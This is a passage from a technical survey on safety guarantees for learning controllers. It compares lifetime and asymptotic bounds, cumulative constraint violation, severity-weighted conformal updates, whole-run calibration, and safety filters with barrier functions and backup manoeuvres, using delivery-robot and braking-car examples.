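A related objection concerns value learning, in which a system infers from observations what people want. Some sequence of observations would lead even a correctly built system to infer that people are better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and there is a tiny but positive chance that they produce exactly that sequence, so nobody can prove that the system is safe for its whole life with probability 1. It can only be asymptotically safe, because over a long time such faults settle at a low, steady rate that a competent learner can allow for.

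A guarantee can be useful without being certain, so the objection defeats only a claim of certainty. Cohen and Hutter bound the chance of failure over an entire lifetime, and Kosoy's regret bound holds for a stated horizon. Both assume the learner's hardware is faultless, so an engineer would have to add the probability of a harmful fault. If that probability is one in a billion, the total barely changes.

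Asymptotic safety on its own is a much weaker guarantee. A robot with a hazard of 0.001 in each of its first 10,000 rounds and no hazard afterwards is asymptotically as safe as a robot can be, but it will almost certainly not survive those first 10,000 rounds. An asymptotic guarantee does not limit the hazards in early rounds, and in an irreversible environment those hazards can determine whether the robot survives at all.

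### How safe the mentor has to be

The safety of all these methods depends on the person they ask. Plaut and colleagues measure the learner's regret against the mentor's performance, so the guarantee means almost nothing if the mentor is likely to fail. For example, a mentor with a one in 100,000 chance of failing in each round has only a 0.005% chance of surviving a million rounds, and a learner that was certain to fail would have a regret no larger than that. Plaut and colleagues conclude that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists it may be better to give up the application.

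Kosoy's condition is stricter still, because the adviser must never give up any long-term value. If a dam above the town is already cracking, every hour of delay risks permanent loss. An adviser who hesitates, or who does not know how to repair a dam, then fails the condition without doing anything reckless.

Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor to act instead of relying on the mentor to veto dangerous actions. They reason that a person may not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions in time to stop it, yet may never carry out such a sequence because it is complex and unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea in an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to its mentor and asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so.

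A mentor costs money and may be too slow for a robot that has to decide within a tenth of a second. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always has a reward of 0. Otherwise, the agent follows an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The theory caps this policy's reward at 1 but puts no limit on the loss. It assumes instead that the reward changes at a rate of at most L as situations become less familiar.

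The learner acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of T, the number of rounds. The learner divides this region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once evidence shows that acting there is harmful. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so the expected loss from any one action is at most about 14 × L. This limit lets the learner learn from mistakes that are bad but bearable. If inputs are drawn independently from one fixed source, its average regret tends to zero, though slowly when there are many dimensions or many unfamiliar inputs.

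Liaw and Plaut also prove that some caution is necessary. A learner that always acts in its first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no learner can do well, and the only safe choice is to do nothing in every round. They acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only when the number of rounds, T, is fixed, since a long enough run could make up for any finite loss. Their model therefore leaves out true absorbing states. It also requires an idle option that is always safe, which a robot in traffic may not have.

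### What counts as similar

Without local generalization, even a good mentor is not enough to guarantee that the learner avoids catastrophe. If any departure from the mentor's action is certain to cause a catastrophe, the learner must make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding all mistakes is impossible in general, even with smooth inputs and a policy class of finite VC dimension.

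Plaut and colleagues illustrate similarity with X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably have much the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only the size would break the assumption. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the learner needs only a reliable way to tell how far a new case is from the stored ones, not the description itself. That amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they acknowledge is a major open problem.

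Even when the assumption holds, abrupt harms increase the number of rounds needed to reach a given regret bound. Suppose that, at the edge of a quay, one centimetre separates a safe turn from a certain fall. With distances in metres, L is then at least 100. Because the regret bound is proportional to L, the robot needs a million times as many rounds to reach the same bound as it would with L = 1, even with a single input dimension.

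A system might instead learn which changes are irreversible by watching the order of events. If cups go from whole to broken but never from broken to whole, the change is probably permanent. *REVERSAL-BENCH* describes a gap in this approach. Once an object has fallen to the floor beyond a robot's reach, nothing moves, so the sequence of states looks the same forwards and backwards. A detector that relies on order cannot distinguish this object from one resting safely on a table.

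## Stricter measures: severity, single steps and whole runs

Learners that avoid catastrophe need a trustworthy mentor or a reliable test of familiarity, and many systems have neither. Other guarantees are weaker than a guarantee of survival but stricter than a low average. One limits CVaR, which counts only the worst losses. Others stop good rounds from offsetting bad ones, weight errors by severity, keep the chance of error steady from step to step, or limit the chance of any failure during a run.

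### Violations that cannot cancel

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 100 cm away from people. Let g(t) be 100 minus its distance in centimetres in round t, so g is positive when the robot is too close and negative when it is farther away than required. The robot stays 101 cm away in 99 rounds and passes somebody at 1 cm in one round. g is −1 in each of the 99 safe rounds and 99 in the round with the violation, so the safe rounds offset the violation and g adds up to 0.

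A rule that limits only this sum is a long-term constraint:

g(1) + g(2) + … + g(T) ≤ 0

Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011) proposed it in *Trading Regret for Efficiency* to save computing time. The usual algorithm moves every decision that breaks a constraint to the nearest one that satisfies it, which can be slow when the constraints are complicated. Their faster algorithm lets the sum exceed 0 by an amount of order T^(3/4), so the average excess tends to zero.

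The conformal controller's guarantee has the same form, with g(t) = ℓ(t) − ε. In the threshold cycle, where ε is 0.01, 99 harmless rounds each fall 0.01 below the target, which offsets one collision that exceeds it by 0.99.

Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, limit a different sum:

[g(1)]₊² + [g(2)]₊² + … + [g(T)]₊²

Here [g]₊ equals g when g is positive and 0 otherwise. Rounds below the limit now add nothing, so they cannot offset a violation. Squaring also makes one large violation count for more than many small ones with the same total. The table compares four measures over 100 rounds.

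| Robot's distance from people | Sum of g | Largest sum over consecutive rounds | Sum of violations | Sum of squared violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 rounds at 101 cm, then one at 1 cm | 0 | 99 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 99 rounds at 99 cm, then one at 199 cm | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 101 cm and 99 cm in turn | 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, calls the measure in the third column "budget violation". It equals the reserve a system needs if using more than the budget drains the reserve and using less refills it, as with a battery. Aggarwal considers it unsuitable where any violation is unacceptable.

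Yuan and Lamperski prove that their algorithm keeps the sum of squared violations within order √T. If the constant is 1, as assumed for the figures here, that sum can reach 1,000 over a million rounds, enough for 1,000 violations of size 1. The bound would also allow one violation to grow in proportion to T^(1/4). They therefore prove that the violation in each round is at most of order T^(−1/6) if the run is long, the constraint is smooth and the first decision satisfies it. This limit is 0.1 for a million rounds, and halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. However, their constraint is fixed and known in advance, so a system with enough computing power could obey it in every round.

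The problem is harder when constraints change and the learner sees each one only after acting. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, report that the best general bound on the sum of violations, for algorithms with regret of order √T, is of order √T × log T. For decisions with two dimensions, they improve it to order T^(1/3). Their algorithm stores every constraint it has seen and chooses only among decisions that satisfy them all. Each violation cuts a piece off the remaining set, which reduces its area or its perimeter, and neither can shrink forever. The conformal controller does not store past constraints. Even with stored constraints, the improved bound for a million rounds equals 400 violations of the largest possible size. The proof assumes that at least one decision satisfies every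 constraint that will arrive.

These results also need exact readings of the constraint. Aggarwal shows why with two situations that look identical to the learner. In one, the limit stays at 0.5 and a faulty sensor adds or subtracts 0.3 at random. In the other, the sensor is exact and the limit jumps by 0.3 either way. A learner that stays well below 0.5 gives up reward needlessly in the first, and a learner that does not will often break the limit in the second. Over T rounds, either the expected regret in the first or the expected sum of violations in the second is at least 0.1 × T. Budget violation can stay within order √(T log T) despite such noise, because the sensor's errors cancel out, as the violations do.

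Clipping at zero also prevents cancellation only at the level where it is applied. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) clips the expected total violation of each episode, so safe episodes cannot make up for an early bad one. Good and bad steps within an episode still cancel, because they are summed before clipping.

### Weighting errors by severity

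Adaptive conformal inference records only whether an error happened, so its update is the same after a near miss and after a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this "severity-blindness" in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*.

Their controller forecasts how far each possible action would leave the system inside its safety limit, and accepts only actions whose forecast is at least as large as a margin. The margin is a quantile of past forecasting errors. With a setting of δ = 0.1, for example, it covers 90% of them, and a larger δ means a smaller margin and bolder behaviour. After each round the controller computes

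loss = error × (1 + w × cost)

next δ = δ + γ × (α − loss)

The error is 1 if the forecast was wrong by more than the margin, and 0 otherwise. The cost ranges from 0, if the system stayed inside the limit, to 1, for the worst possible violation. The designer chooses the target α, the step size γ and the weight w. Setting w = 0 gives the ordinary update. The table uses α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and w = 100, which are among the settings Wu and colleagues tested.

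| Outcome | Loss | Change in δ | Change under the ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error within the margin | 0 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Forecast error beyond the margin, no violation | 1 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| Forecast error beyond the margin, violation with cost 0.02 | 3 | −0.029 | −0.009 |
| Forecast error beyond the margin, violation with cost 1 | 101 | −1.009 | −0.009 |

In the last case, δ falls from 0.1 to −0.909 and takes 909 harmless rounds to return to 0. While δ is below 0, the margin equals the largest forecasting error the designer considers possible.

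As in the usual proof, the average loss converges to α because δ stays within fixed limits. The controller accepts only actions predicted to stay within the limit, so a violation can happen only when the forecast is wrong by more than the margin. Violations are therefore no more frequent than such errors, and their long-run frequency is at most α. The loss also includes w × cost, so the long-run average cost is at most α/w. In the example, these bounds are 10% and 0.001.

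The same argument gives a trade-off between how often errors happen and how much they cost:

error rate × (1 + w × average cost per error) = α

If errors in a crowded market have an average severity of 0.09, the error rate settles at 1% instead of 10%. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the weighted update also led to fewer and milder violations than the ordinary one.

Both bounds still concern averages. Over a million rounds, the weighted rule with these settings allows 991 violations with maximum loss, compared with about 100,000 for the ordinary update. A larger w reduces the number of violations, but never below one, because the controller learns that an action is disastrous only by taking it. With w = 10,000, the controller would need about 100,000 harmless rounds after that violation to return to its earlier setting.

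Wu and colleagues assume that the cost has a known upper bound, arguing that physical damage is usually finite. This bound is the loss cap again, and someone has to choose its value for a death. They also assume that at least one action passes the test in every state the system can reach, however large the margin. This rules out absorbing states such as the bottom of the canal, where the robot has no safe action left.

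One argument for using averages is that strict safety, in which the system never breaks its limit, is often unattainable. Proofs of strict safety usually need an accurate model and surroundings that do not change. If the system ends up outside its limit anyway, a controller required to stay inside may have no permissible action, whereas one with a risk budget can still take actions that may limit the damage.

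The argument is convincing for violations that a system can recover from, but it is hard to reconcile with their second assumption. They expect designers to meet that assumption with a recovery policy, such as emergency braking, that satisfies the limit under worst-case uncertainty. A system with such a policy could be strictly safe by using it all the time, but it could not stay strictly safe and also get much work done. Designers therefore have to decide how much risk the extra work is worth, and an average cost gives little help with that decision when a violation is irreversible.

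### Steady risk at each step

Weighting errors by severity does not keep the chance of an error steady from one round to the next. Gui and colleagues found that, for independent draws from one source, keeping the long-run error rate within κT^(−r) of its target reduces accuracy at single steps once r exceeds 1/2.

The reason is that errors vary randomly, like coin tosses. Over a million rounds, the error count of an ideal forecaster with a steady 10% chance of error has a standard deviation of 300. The requirement limits the count's deviation to κT^(1−r). If this limit is much more than 300, the ideal forecaster's count rarely reaches it. If it is much less, the count repeatedly reaches the limit by chance, and the forecaster has to depart from the ideal to bring it back.

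The width of the band determines the number of departures. A count that varies by chance takes about W² rounds to drift across a band of width W, and each crossing requires about W corrections. In T rounds there are about T/W² crossings, and so about T/W corrections, a number of order T^r. The table sets all constants to 1, so the last column shows only the scale.

| r | Permitted deviation after a million rounds | Departures forced by the requirement |
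|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15,849 errors | A number that stops growing with T |
| 0.5 | 1,000 errors | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 63 errors | 15,849 |
| 1 | 1 error | A fixed share of all rounds |

A real forecaster also has to learn the right threshold from data, which adds about √T departures, or 1,000 here, even without the requirement. For r up to 1/2, the requirement adds no more than that in order of magnitude.

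The constant-step controller has r = 1, which gives the tightest control but the least steady risk. Suppose its step size and target are both 0.1 and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an error happens when its chance is 10%, the chance falls to 1% in the next round. Each success then raises it by one percentage point, so nine successes bring it back to 10%. The chance keeps swinging like this forever, even if the data never change. Shrinking step sizes reduce the swings, but for every r between 0 and 1 the total still grows in proportion to T^((1+r)/2), which is faster than necessary.

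Gui and colleagues' method achieves the best possible rate. It uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the next outcome could push the error count out of its band. It issues a set that includes every possible outcome if one more error would make the count too high, and an empty set, which forces an error, if one more success would make it too low.

Forcing errors would be absurd for a robot, and an appendix to the paper shows that it is unnecessary. The penalty grows faster than the usual √T only if the limits on too many errors and too few errors are both tight. An operator who cares only about having too many can make that limit as tight as possible and leave the other loose, and the penalty will still grow no faster than √T.

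Even a perfectly steady chance of error limits neither the severity of an error nor the number of errors in a long run.

### From single steps to whole runs

Suppose each step of a delivery has at most a 1% chance of failure. The union bound limits the chance of at least one failure to the sum of the chances for each step. A 50-step delivery therefore has at least a 50% chance of finishing without a failure, but for 100 steps the bound guarantees nothing. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to turn safety levels for single steps into one for a robot's whole path.

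If failures in different steps were independent, the chance of a clean run would be 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. The union bound is lower because it holds for every kind of dependence, and the threshold cycle shows that it can be exact. The robot in that cycle collides once every 100 rounds, so if a delivery begins at a random point in the cycle, each step has a 1% chance of a collision. A delivery of 50 steps then has a 50% chance of including a collision, and a delivery of 100 steps is certain to include one.

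*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) starts with a limit for the whole run and divides it among the steps, as Wang and Gros do, so a 5% allowance over 50 steps gives each step 0.1%. A planner could also divide the 5% unequally, giving 0.05% to each of 40 quiet steps and 0.3% to each of ten steps through a crowd. But small allowances require a lot of data, because conformal prediction needs at least 999 recorded runs to give a finite margin for an error rate of 0.1%.

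Calibrating on whole runs reduces this number to 19. The method divides the forecasting error at each step of a recorded run by a typical error for that step, and keeps only the largest result from each run. With 99 recorded runs and a 5% allowance, it uses the 95th smallest of these results to set the margins for every step. In a new run, all the forecasts stay within their margins with probability at least 95%.

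The gain is largest when errors occur together. Calibrating whole runs counts a run with 30 wrong forecasts as one bad run, whereas the union bound treats the 30 errors as if they had spoiled 30 different runs. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) calibrate whole runs in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* because they consider the union bound overly conservative. They aim to keep the system safe at every step up to a chosen horizon with high probability, and they point out that methods built for sums of costs do not directly apply to this goal.

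*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) applies the idea to a planner that forecasts every remaining step again at each step. Over 50 steps the planner makes 1,275 forecasts, and a single calibrated number covers them all. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) optimizes the scale for each step to make the margins as small as possible. It uses one group of recorded runs to choose the scales and another to calibrate, because using the same runs for both would invalidate the proof.

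These methods can measure forecasting errors on recordings of pedestrians and set the margins before the robot drives, so unlike the conformal controller, they do not need a collision to learn. The robot is safe if the forecasting errors stay within the margins and the planner finds a path that avoids every place a pedestrian might be within those margins.

This guarantee requires the recorded runs and the new one to be exchangeable, although steps within a run may depend on one another, as *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) notes. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) requires all runs to come from the same closed loop, meaning the same controller in the same kind of surroundings. A robot that carries λ over from one day to the next can violate this condition, because its behaviour depends on what happened the day before. If it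 starts every shift at the same λ, adaptation within the shift is part of the loop. A new controller still needs new recordings if pedestrians react to it differently.

The 95% is also an average over all runs, so it need not hold for each kind of run. If one shift in twenty falls on a market day, the forecasts could fail on every market day and on no other day, and the guarantee would still hold.

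Some systems have one long history rather than repeated runs. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) calibrates forecasts for several steps at once from a single series, but assumes the series is stationary, meaning its statistical pattern does not change over time. A robot that is still driving but may one day sink does not meet that assumption.

Risk accumulates over runs just as it does over steps. If each shift independently has a 5% chance of failure, the robot will more likely than not fail at least once in 14 shifts. To keep the total chance of failure below 0.1% over a year of daily shifts, an operator who combined whole-shift calibration with the union bound would need about 365,000 recorded shifts, or a thousand years of daily driving.

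## Adding hard constraints to a calibrated controller

An operator who cannot collect a thousand years of recordings can instead forbid the worst actions. A hard constraint is a condition that must hold at every step, regardless of how well the system behaves at other steps. Designers often add one as a second layer on top of a controller tuned to an average. The controller still chooses the action it rates best, but only from those a safety filter allows. The filter is a separate check that runs before every action and replaces any that fails.

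*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a clear version of this design. At each step, a planner proposes 8 or 16 short motions. A learned model predicts how much progress each motion would make and how likely it is to end in a collision, and combines these predictions into a score. A filter with no learned parts checks each motion against the robot's dimensions, joint limits, braking ability and map, and the robot carries out the best-scoring motion that passes. A bad learned model can make the robot choose a poor motion, but never one that the filter has rejected. If a broken network link delays the scores, the robot continues without them and the same checks still apply.

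Putting a large collision penalty into the score would be simpler than adding a hard constraint, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, no finite penalty is enough if the model can be wrong by any amount. Suppose the score is the predicted progress minus 100 times the predicted collision probability, and a motion has a predicted progress of 0.3. If the model puts the collision probability at 0.001 when it is really one half, the penalty is only 0.1 and the score is still positive. A weight of 10,000 would rule the motion out, but if the model's estimate were 0.00001, the penalty would again be only 0.1.

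### A car that can no longer stop

A filter has to look further ahead than the next step. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a broken-down lorry and makes ten decisions per second. It can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The table shows what happens if the car holds its speed for one more step.

| Gap to the lorry | Collision during the step? | Gap after the step | Can the car still stop? |
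|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | No | 38 m | Yes |
| 27 m | No | 25 m | Yes, just |
| 26 m | No | 24 m | No |
| 20 m | No | 18 m | No |

The car must brake at once when the gap is 26 metres. At 20 metres, it will hit the lorry at about 9 m/s even with full braking. A filter that checked only the next step would let the car hold its speed in all four cases.

The filter should therefore keep the car inside an invariant set, which is a set of states from which some action always keeps the system in the set. Here, the set contains every combination of speed v and gap where the gap is at least v²/16 metres. Braking from v to a lower speed w takes (v² − w²)/16 metres, so a car that starts in the set still has at least w²/16 metres left when it reaches speed w, which means it can brake to a halt without leaving the set.

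Recursive feasibility is the corresponding property of plans. It means that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. The car has this property if the filter admits an action only when full braking afterwards would still stop the car in time. At 27 metres, the car can plan to hold its speed for one step and then brake. If no better action passes the filter at the next step, it brakes as planned. Zhong and colleagues include such a stopping-distance check in their filter. For the same reason, the planner in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) computes a complete emergency path alongside the preferred one.

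### The model and the fallback

These calculations protect the car only if they describe it correctly. If a patch of ice cuts the tyres' grip to a quarter, the car brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 100 metres to stop. A filter that assumes a dry road will let the car come far too close to the lorry. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) includes such a patch in a simulated driving test, where the car has no information about the ice until it reaches it.

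Zhong and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the checks that the executed action has passed. It doesn't cover a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

The fallback also has to work from every state the system can reach. Zhong and colleagues require engineers to verify before deployment that the robot can brake safely from every state in its operating range. Engineers have to repeat this check for each type of robot, because a stopping distance learned from one may be unsafe for another.

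### Backup policies with proved recovery

Kim and colleagues call an escape manoeuvre a "backup policy" only if it is proven to bring the system, within a fixed time, into a set of states that the same manoeuvre never leaves, such as standing still in a lay-by. They also use manoeuvres without such a proof, such as a sharp lane change, if a simulation of the next few seconds shows no violation.

Their filter keeps a library of manoeuvres, which in the driving test are braking, changing lane to the left or right, and carrying on as planned. Each decision has four steps:

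1. The filter simulates every manoeuvre over a short period (three seconds in the driving test) and records its smallest safety margin.
2. It discards the manoeuvres that would break a limit.
3. For each remaining manoeuvre, it works out which commands to the steering and motor would keep that manoeuvre available.
4. It selects the manoeuvre that leaves the widest range of commands, and applies the command in this range that is closest to what the ordinary controller wanted.

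The third step uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and 0 at its edge. The filter limits how fast h can fall, and the limit becomes stricter near the edge. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) uses a discrete-time version, h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(t). With γ = 0.2, h can fall by at most 20% per step, for example from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64. It never reaches 0 as long as some command satisfies the condition at every step.

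Kim and colleagues' filter can guarantee safety at every step only if every manoeuvre in the library is a proved backup whose simulated margin is a valid barrier function, and neither the vehicle's behaviour nor the limits change. The applied command then keeps the selected manoeuvre's margin above 0, so that manoeuvre is still available at the next step, where the same argument applies.

When a manoeuvre has no proof of recovery, the guarantee covers only the simulated seconds, and only if the car carries out the manoeuvre. For example, a lane change could be safe for the three seconds simulated and hit a wall in the fourth. Kim and colleagues accept this limit because recovery is hard to prove for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves.

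A larger library makes it more likely that a safe manoeuvre is available. Suppose some manoeuvre, in the library or not, would clear every obstacle by half a metre. Then any library manoeuvre that always stays less than half a metre from that path is also collision-free. Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds for the present model and the obstacles seen so far.

A filter also needs assumed limits on what other road users will do. If it has to guard against every driver braking or swerving as hard as physics allows, the car can hardly move in dense traffic. Yang and colleagues start with a smaller set of accelerations for each nearby driver and enlarge it whenever that driver's acceleration falls outside it. The set never shrinks, so observations can only make the car more cautious.

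However, the set can be too small at first. Suppose it allows for braking at up to 2 m/s², and a driver at 20 m/s suddenly brakes at 8 m/s². Two seconds later, the car is 12 metres behind the rearmost position forecast when the braking began. Yang and colleagues note that their method matches a worst-case analysis only if the initial data already include the worst-case accelerations.

### Filters that learn their own margin

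A robot that works from camera images usually has no formula such as v²/16, so designers train a neural network to estimate a value function. This is the smallest safety margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the braking car, it is the gap minus the stopping distance. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. The usual filter switches to a learned safe policy when the estimated value of the proposed action falls below a fixed threshold. But the network's errors vary from place to place, so a threshold that works in familiar surroundings may be too low elsewhere.

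In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) let the threshold change as the robot runs. After each step, their method, ACoFi, compares the estimated value with one computed from the next camera image and records any overestimate. It raises the threshold by a margin equal to a quantile of the past overestimates. It sets the quantile using the update rule of Gibbs and Candès, counting an overestimate larger than the margin as an error.

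ACoFi guarantees that, averaged over the long run, the share of steps with an overestimate larger than the margin is at most the chosen rate α. With settings from one of Huriot and colleagues' tests (α = 0.2 and a step size of 0.05), the theorem allows up to 217 such errors in the first 1,000 steps. They call this a soft guarantee and say that the filter does not prevent every action that leads to a negative value. They do not certify the learned safe policy either. The value function is itself an approximation, so a crash can still happen after a positive estimate and may not happen after a negative one.

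*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a further weakness in ACoFi, which checks its value function against a target that comes partly from the same value function. Filters of this kind often learn the value function inside a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will see next. If the world model is wrong, the value function and the target can agree and both be wrong. In one of the paper's simulations, a car crosses a slippery patch where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data, and ACoFi does not react strongly enough to prevent a collision.

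Their own filter compares the world model's predicted state with the state inferred from the next camera image. After large mismatches, it widens the range of possible next states and bases its decision on the worst value in that range. A large mismatch is direct evidence that the world model is wrong, but it becomes visible only after the robot has moved.

### Promises about a new run or a new decision

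Cao and Bansal cap the width of this range because the rule of Gibbs and Candès sometimes gives an infinite width, and the filter would then have to consider physically meaningless states. They calibrate the cap on whole recorded runs. For example, the designer can find, for each run, the mismatch that only 5% of steps exceed, and then set the cap so that about 90% of these values are at or below it.

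A mismatch falls outside the range if it is larger than either the adaptive width or the cap. With α = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and runs of 1,000 steps, the usual long-run bound ensures that the mismatch exceeds the adaptive width in at most 11.9% of steps, whatever data arrive. In at least 90% of new runs, it exceeds the calibrated cap in at most 5% of steps. In those runs, the mismatch therefore falls outside the range in at most 16.9% of steps.

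This guarantee applies to a random new run and, within that run, to an average over steps. It limits prediction errors, not collisions, and it requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. A run across ice is not exchangeable with recordings of only dry roads, so the guarantee is weakest in the situations the designer added the adaptive margin to handle.

Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, use past episodes to calibrate a method that monitors an existing policy and warns of a failure a chosen time in advance. If new episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes, the method keeps the rate of failures without a timely warning below a limit set by the user. This guarantee also applies to a random new run.

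The warning helps only if it leaves the system enough time to do something useful. The car takes 2.5 seconds to brake to a halt from 20 m/s, so with less warning than that it could not stop fully in time.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from an old one whose expected loss is known to be acceptable. The method caps each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the old one, then rescales the capped probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The table shows an example for the delivery robot with β = 5.

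| Action | Old policy | New policy | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90% | 10% | 22% |
| Take a detour | 9% | 30% | 67% |
| Cut through the crowd | 1% | 60% | 11% |

To choose β, the method reweights losses recorded under earlier policies to estimate the expected loss of each combined policy. Like conformal risk control, it counts the next, unseen decision at the largest possible loss, B. Starting from a small β, it tries larger values and stops before the estimate first exceeds the target α. The expected loss of the next decision is then at most

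α + max(α, B − α) × s

where s measures how strongly the choice of β depends on any single recorded example. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the limit is 0.118.

This guarantee covers a random new decision, averaged over situations and the recorded data. Prinster and colleagues say that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation. It is also not a hard constraint. In the table, the robot is 11 times as likely to cut through the crowd as under the old policy. The theorem requires the old policy to give some probability to every action the new one might take, so β can make an action less likely but cannot rule it out.

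### When no action passes the filter

A proof of safety at every step requires that some action always passes the filter, and calibrated margins can make this harder. Vu and Nguyen's robot balances on a ball and plans 2.5 seconds ahead. They surround each predicted obstacle with a margin that covers 90% of past forecasting errors, which grows from 1.7 cm for the present position to 61 cm at the end of the plan. If two obstacles are 1.5 metres apart, the 61 cm margins leave a gap of 28 cm, too narrow for a robot 50 cm wide. Covering 99% of the errors would require wider margins and close more gaps.

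Vu and Nguyen therefore soften the constraint with a slack variable σ, which is 0 or positive:

h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(t) − σ(t)

The planner adds 10,000 × σ to the objective it minimizes. It can then satisfy the constraint in any situation by making σ large enough, but this turns the constraint into a penalty, which has the weakness described earlier. This is still sensible for a robot that would fall over without commands. Operators should count how often σ is above 0, as Vu and Nguyen do, because the plan does not keep the intended clearance in those cases. If the solver fails, the robot follows its previous plan, which was based on an older forecast of the obstacles' movements.

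When none of the manoeuvres passes Kim and colleagues' filter, the vehicle carries out the one with the largest simulated margin, without any guarantee. This can still reduce the harm. With the lorry 20 metres away, full braking does not prevent the crash but lowers the impact speed from 20 m/s to 9 m/s.

Zhong and colleagues give their robot a sequence of fallbacks. It stops, backs up to the last place where it had an admissible motion, searches more candidate motions and finally asks a human operator to take over. The robot asks for help only after its other options have failed, whereas Plaut and colleagues' learner asks before it acts in an unfamiliar situation. Stopping therefore has to keep the robot and the people around it safe until the operator responds.

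### When the fallback does harm

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Kim and colleagues simulate a delivery robot in a narrow hospital corridor. If it stops, it blocks the stretchers coming towards it. It cannot outrun them either, because they move at 3 m/s and its top speed is 2.85 m/s. Their filter therefore adds a manoeuvre in which the robot enters a nearby room and waits until the stretchers have passed. A proof that the robot can always stop without hitting anything would not rule out blocking the stretchers.

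A filter can also block an evasive move. Vu and Nguyen's robot has to lean to accelerate, and a filter keeps its tilt below 5.73°. Because the filter allows for errors in its model, the largest tilt the robot can hold in one direction is 3.54°. A planner that relies on larger tilts will plan evasive moves that the filter blocks, and the robot may come closer to an obstacle than planned. Vu and Nguyen avoid this by deriving the planner's acceleration limit from the smaller angle. They could not remove the allowance for model errors, because without it the simulated robot leaned past its tilt limit.

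Harmful fallbacks can also invalidate the average guarantee, because they can break the "eventually safe" condition. If caution makes the robot stop in the corridor, and the operator records a loss for every round it blocks the corridor, lowering λ does not reduce the losses. Designers therefore have to check the condition for the controller and the filter together.

### Whether calibration can loosen the hard layer

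If λ only selects among actions in a fixed safe set, calibration cannot loosen the hard constraints. In Zhong and colleagues' design, the learned scores only select among safe actions, and a conformal controller could replace them. In the threshold cycle, a filter with a correct map would prevent the delivery robot's collisions because it would reject the tight corner at every value of λ.

The answer changes if λ sets the filter's own margin. Suppose the braking car's filter requires an extra margin of m metres beyond the stopping distance, and m starts at 10. A conformal controller adjusts m with a target loss of 0.01 and a step size of one metre. Each decision without a loss reduces m by 1 cm, and a collision with a loss of 1 increases it by 99 cm. After 1,000 harmless decisions, or 100 seconds of driving, the extra margin is gone. The filter then starts to admit states from which the car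 cannot stop in time. If only collisions count as losses, the controller cannot correct this until the car has crashed. Counting near misses would help, but the margin would still shrink whenever losses stayed below the target.

ACoFi can lose its margin in a similar way. With the settings above, 81 consecutive error-free steps are enough to reduce the added margin from its starting level to zero, regardless of the overestimates the filter recorded earlier. The range in Cao and Bansal's filter also narrows after accurate predictions. This keeps the robot useful in familiar surroundings, but it means neither filter has a fixed boundary.

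Designers can combine the two approaches by setting a floor for the margin at what worst-case braking requires. Calibration can then increase the margin but never reduce it below the floor. The floor works like the upper limit on λ that ended the threshold cycle, except that engineers can calculate it from stopping distances. It may be too low if the assumed braking power is wrong.

Even with a fixed safe set, λ matters if the filter fails. While the filter prevents every loss, λ keeps rising, as it did in the empty business park. If a faulty map update then deletes the canal, the filter will allow paths that lead into the water, and a controller with a very high λ will favour the boldest path. An upper limit on λ would keep the controller somewhat cautious even when the filter fails.

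## What simulations have measured

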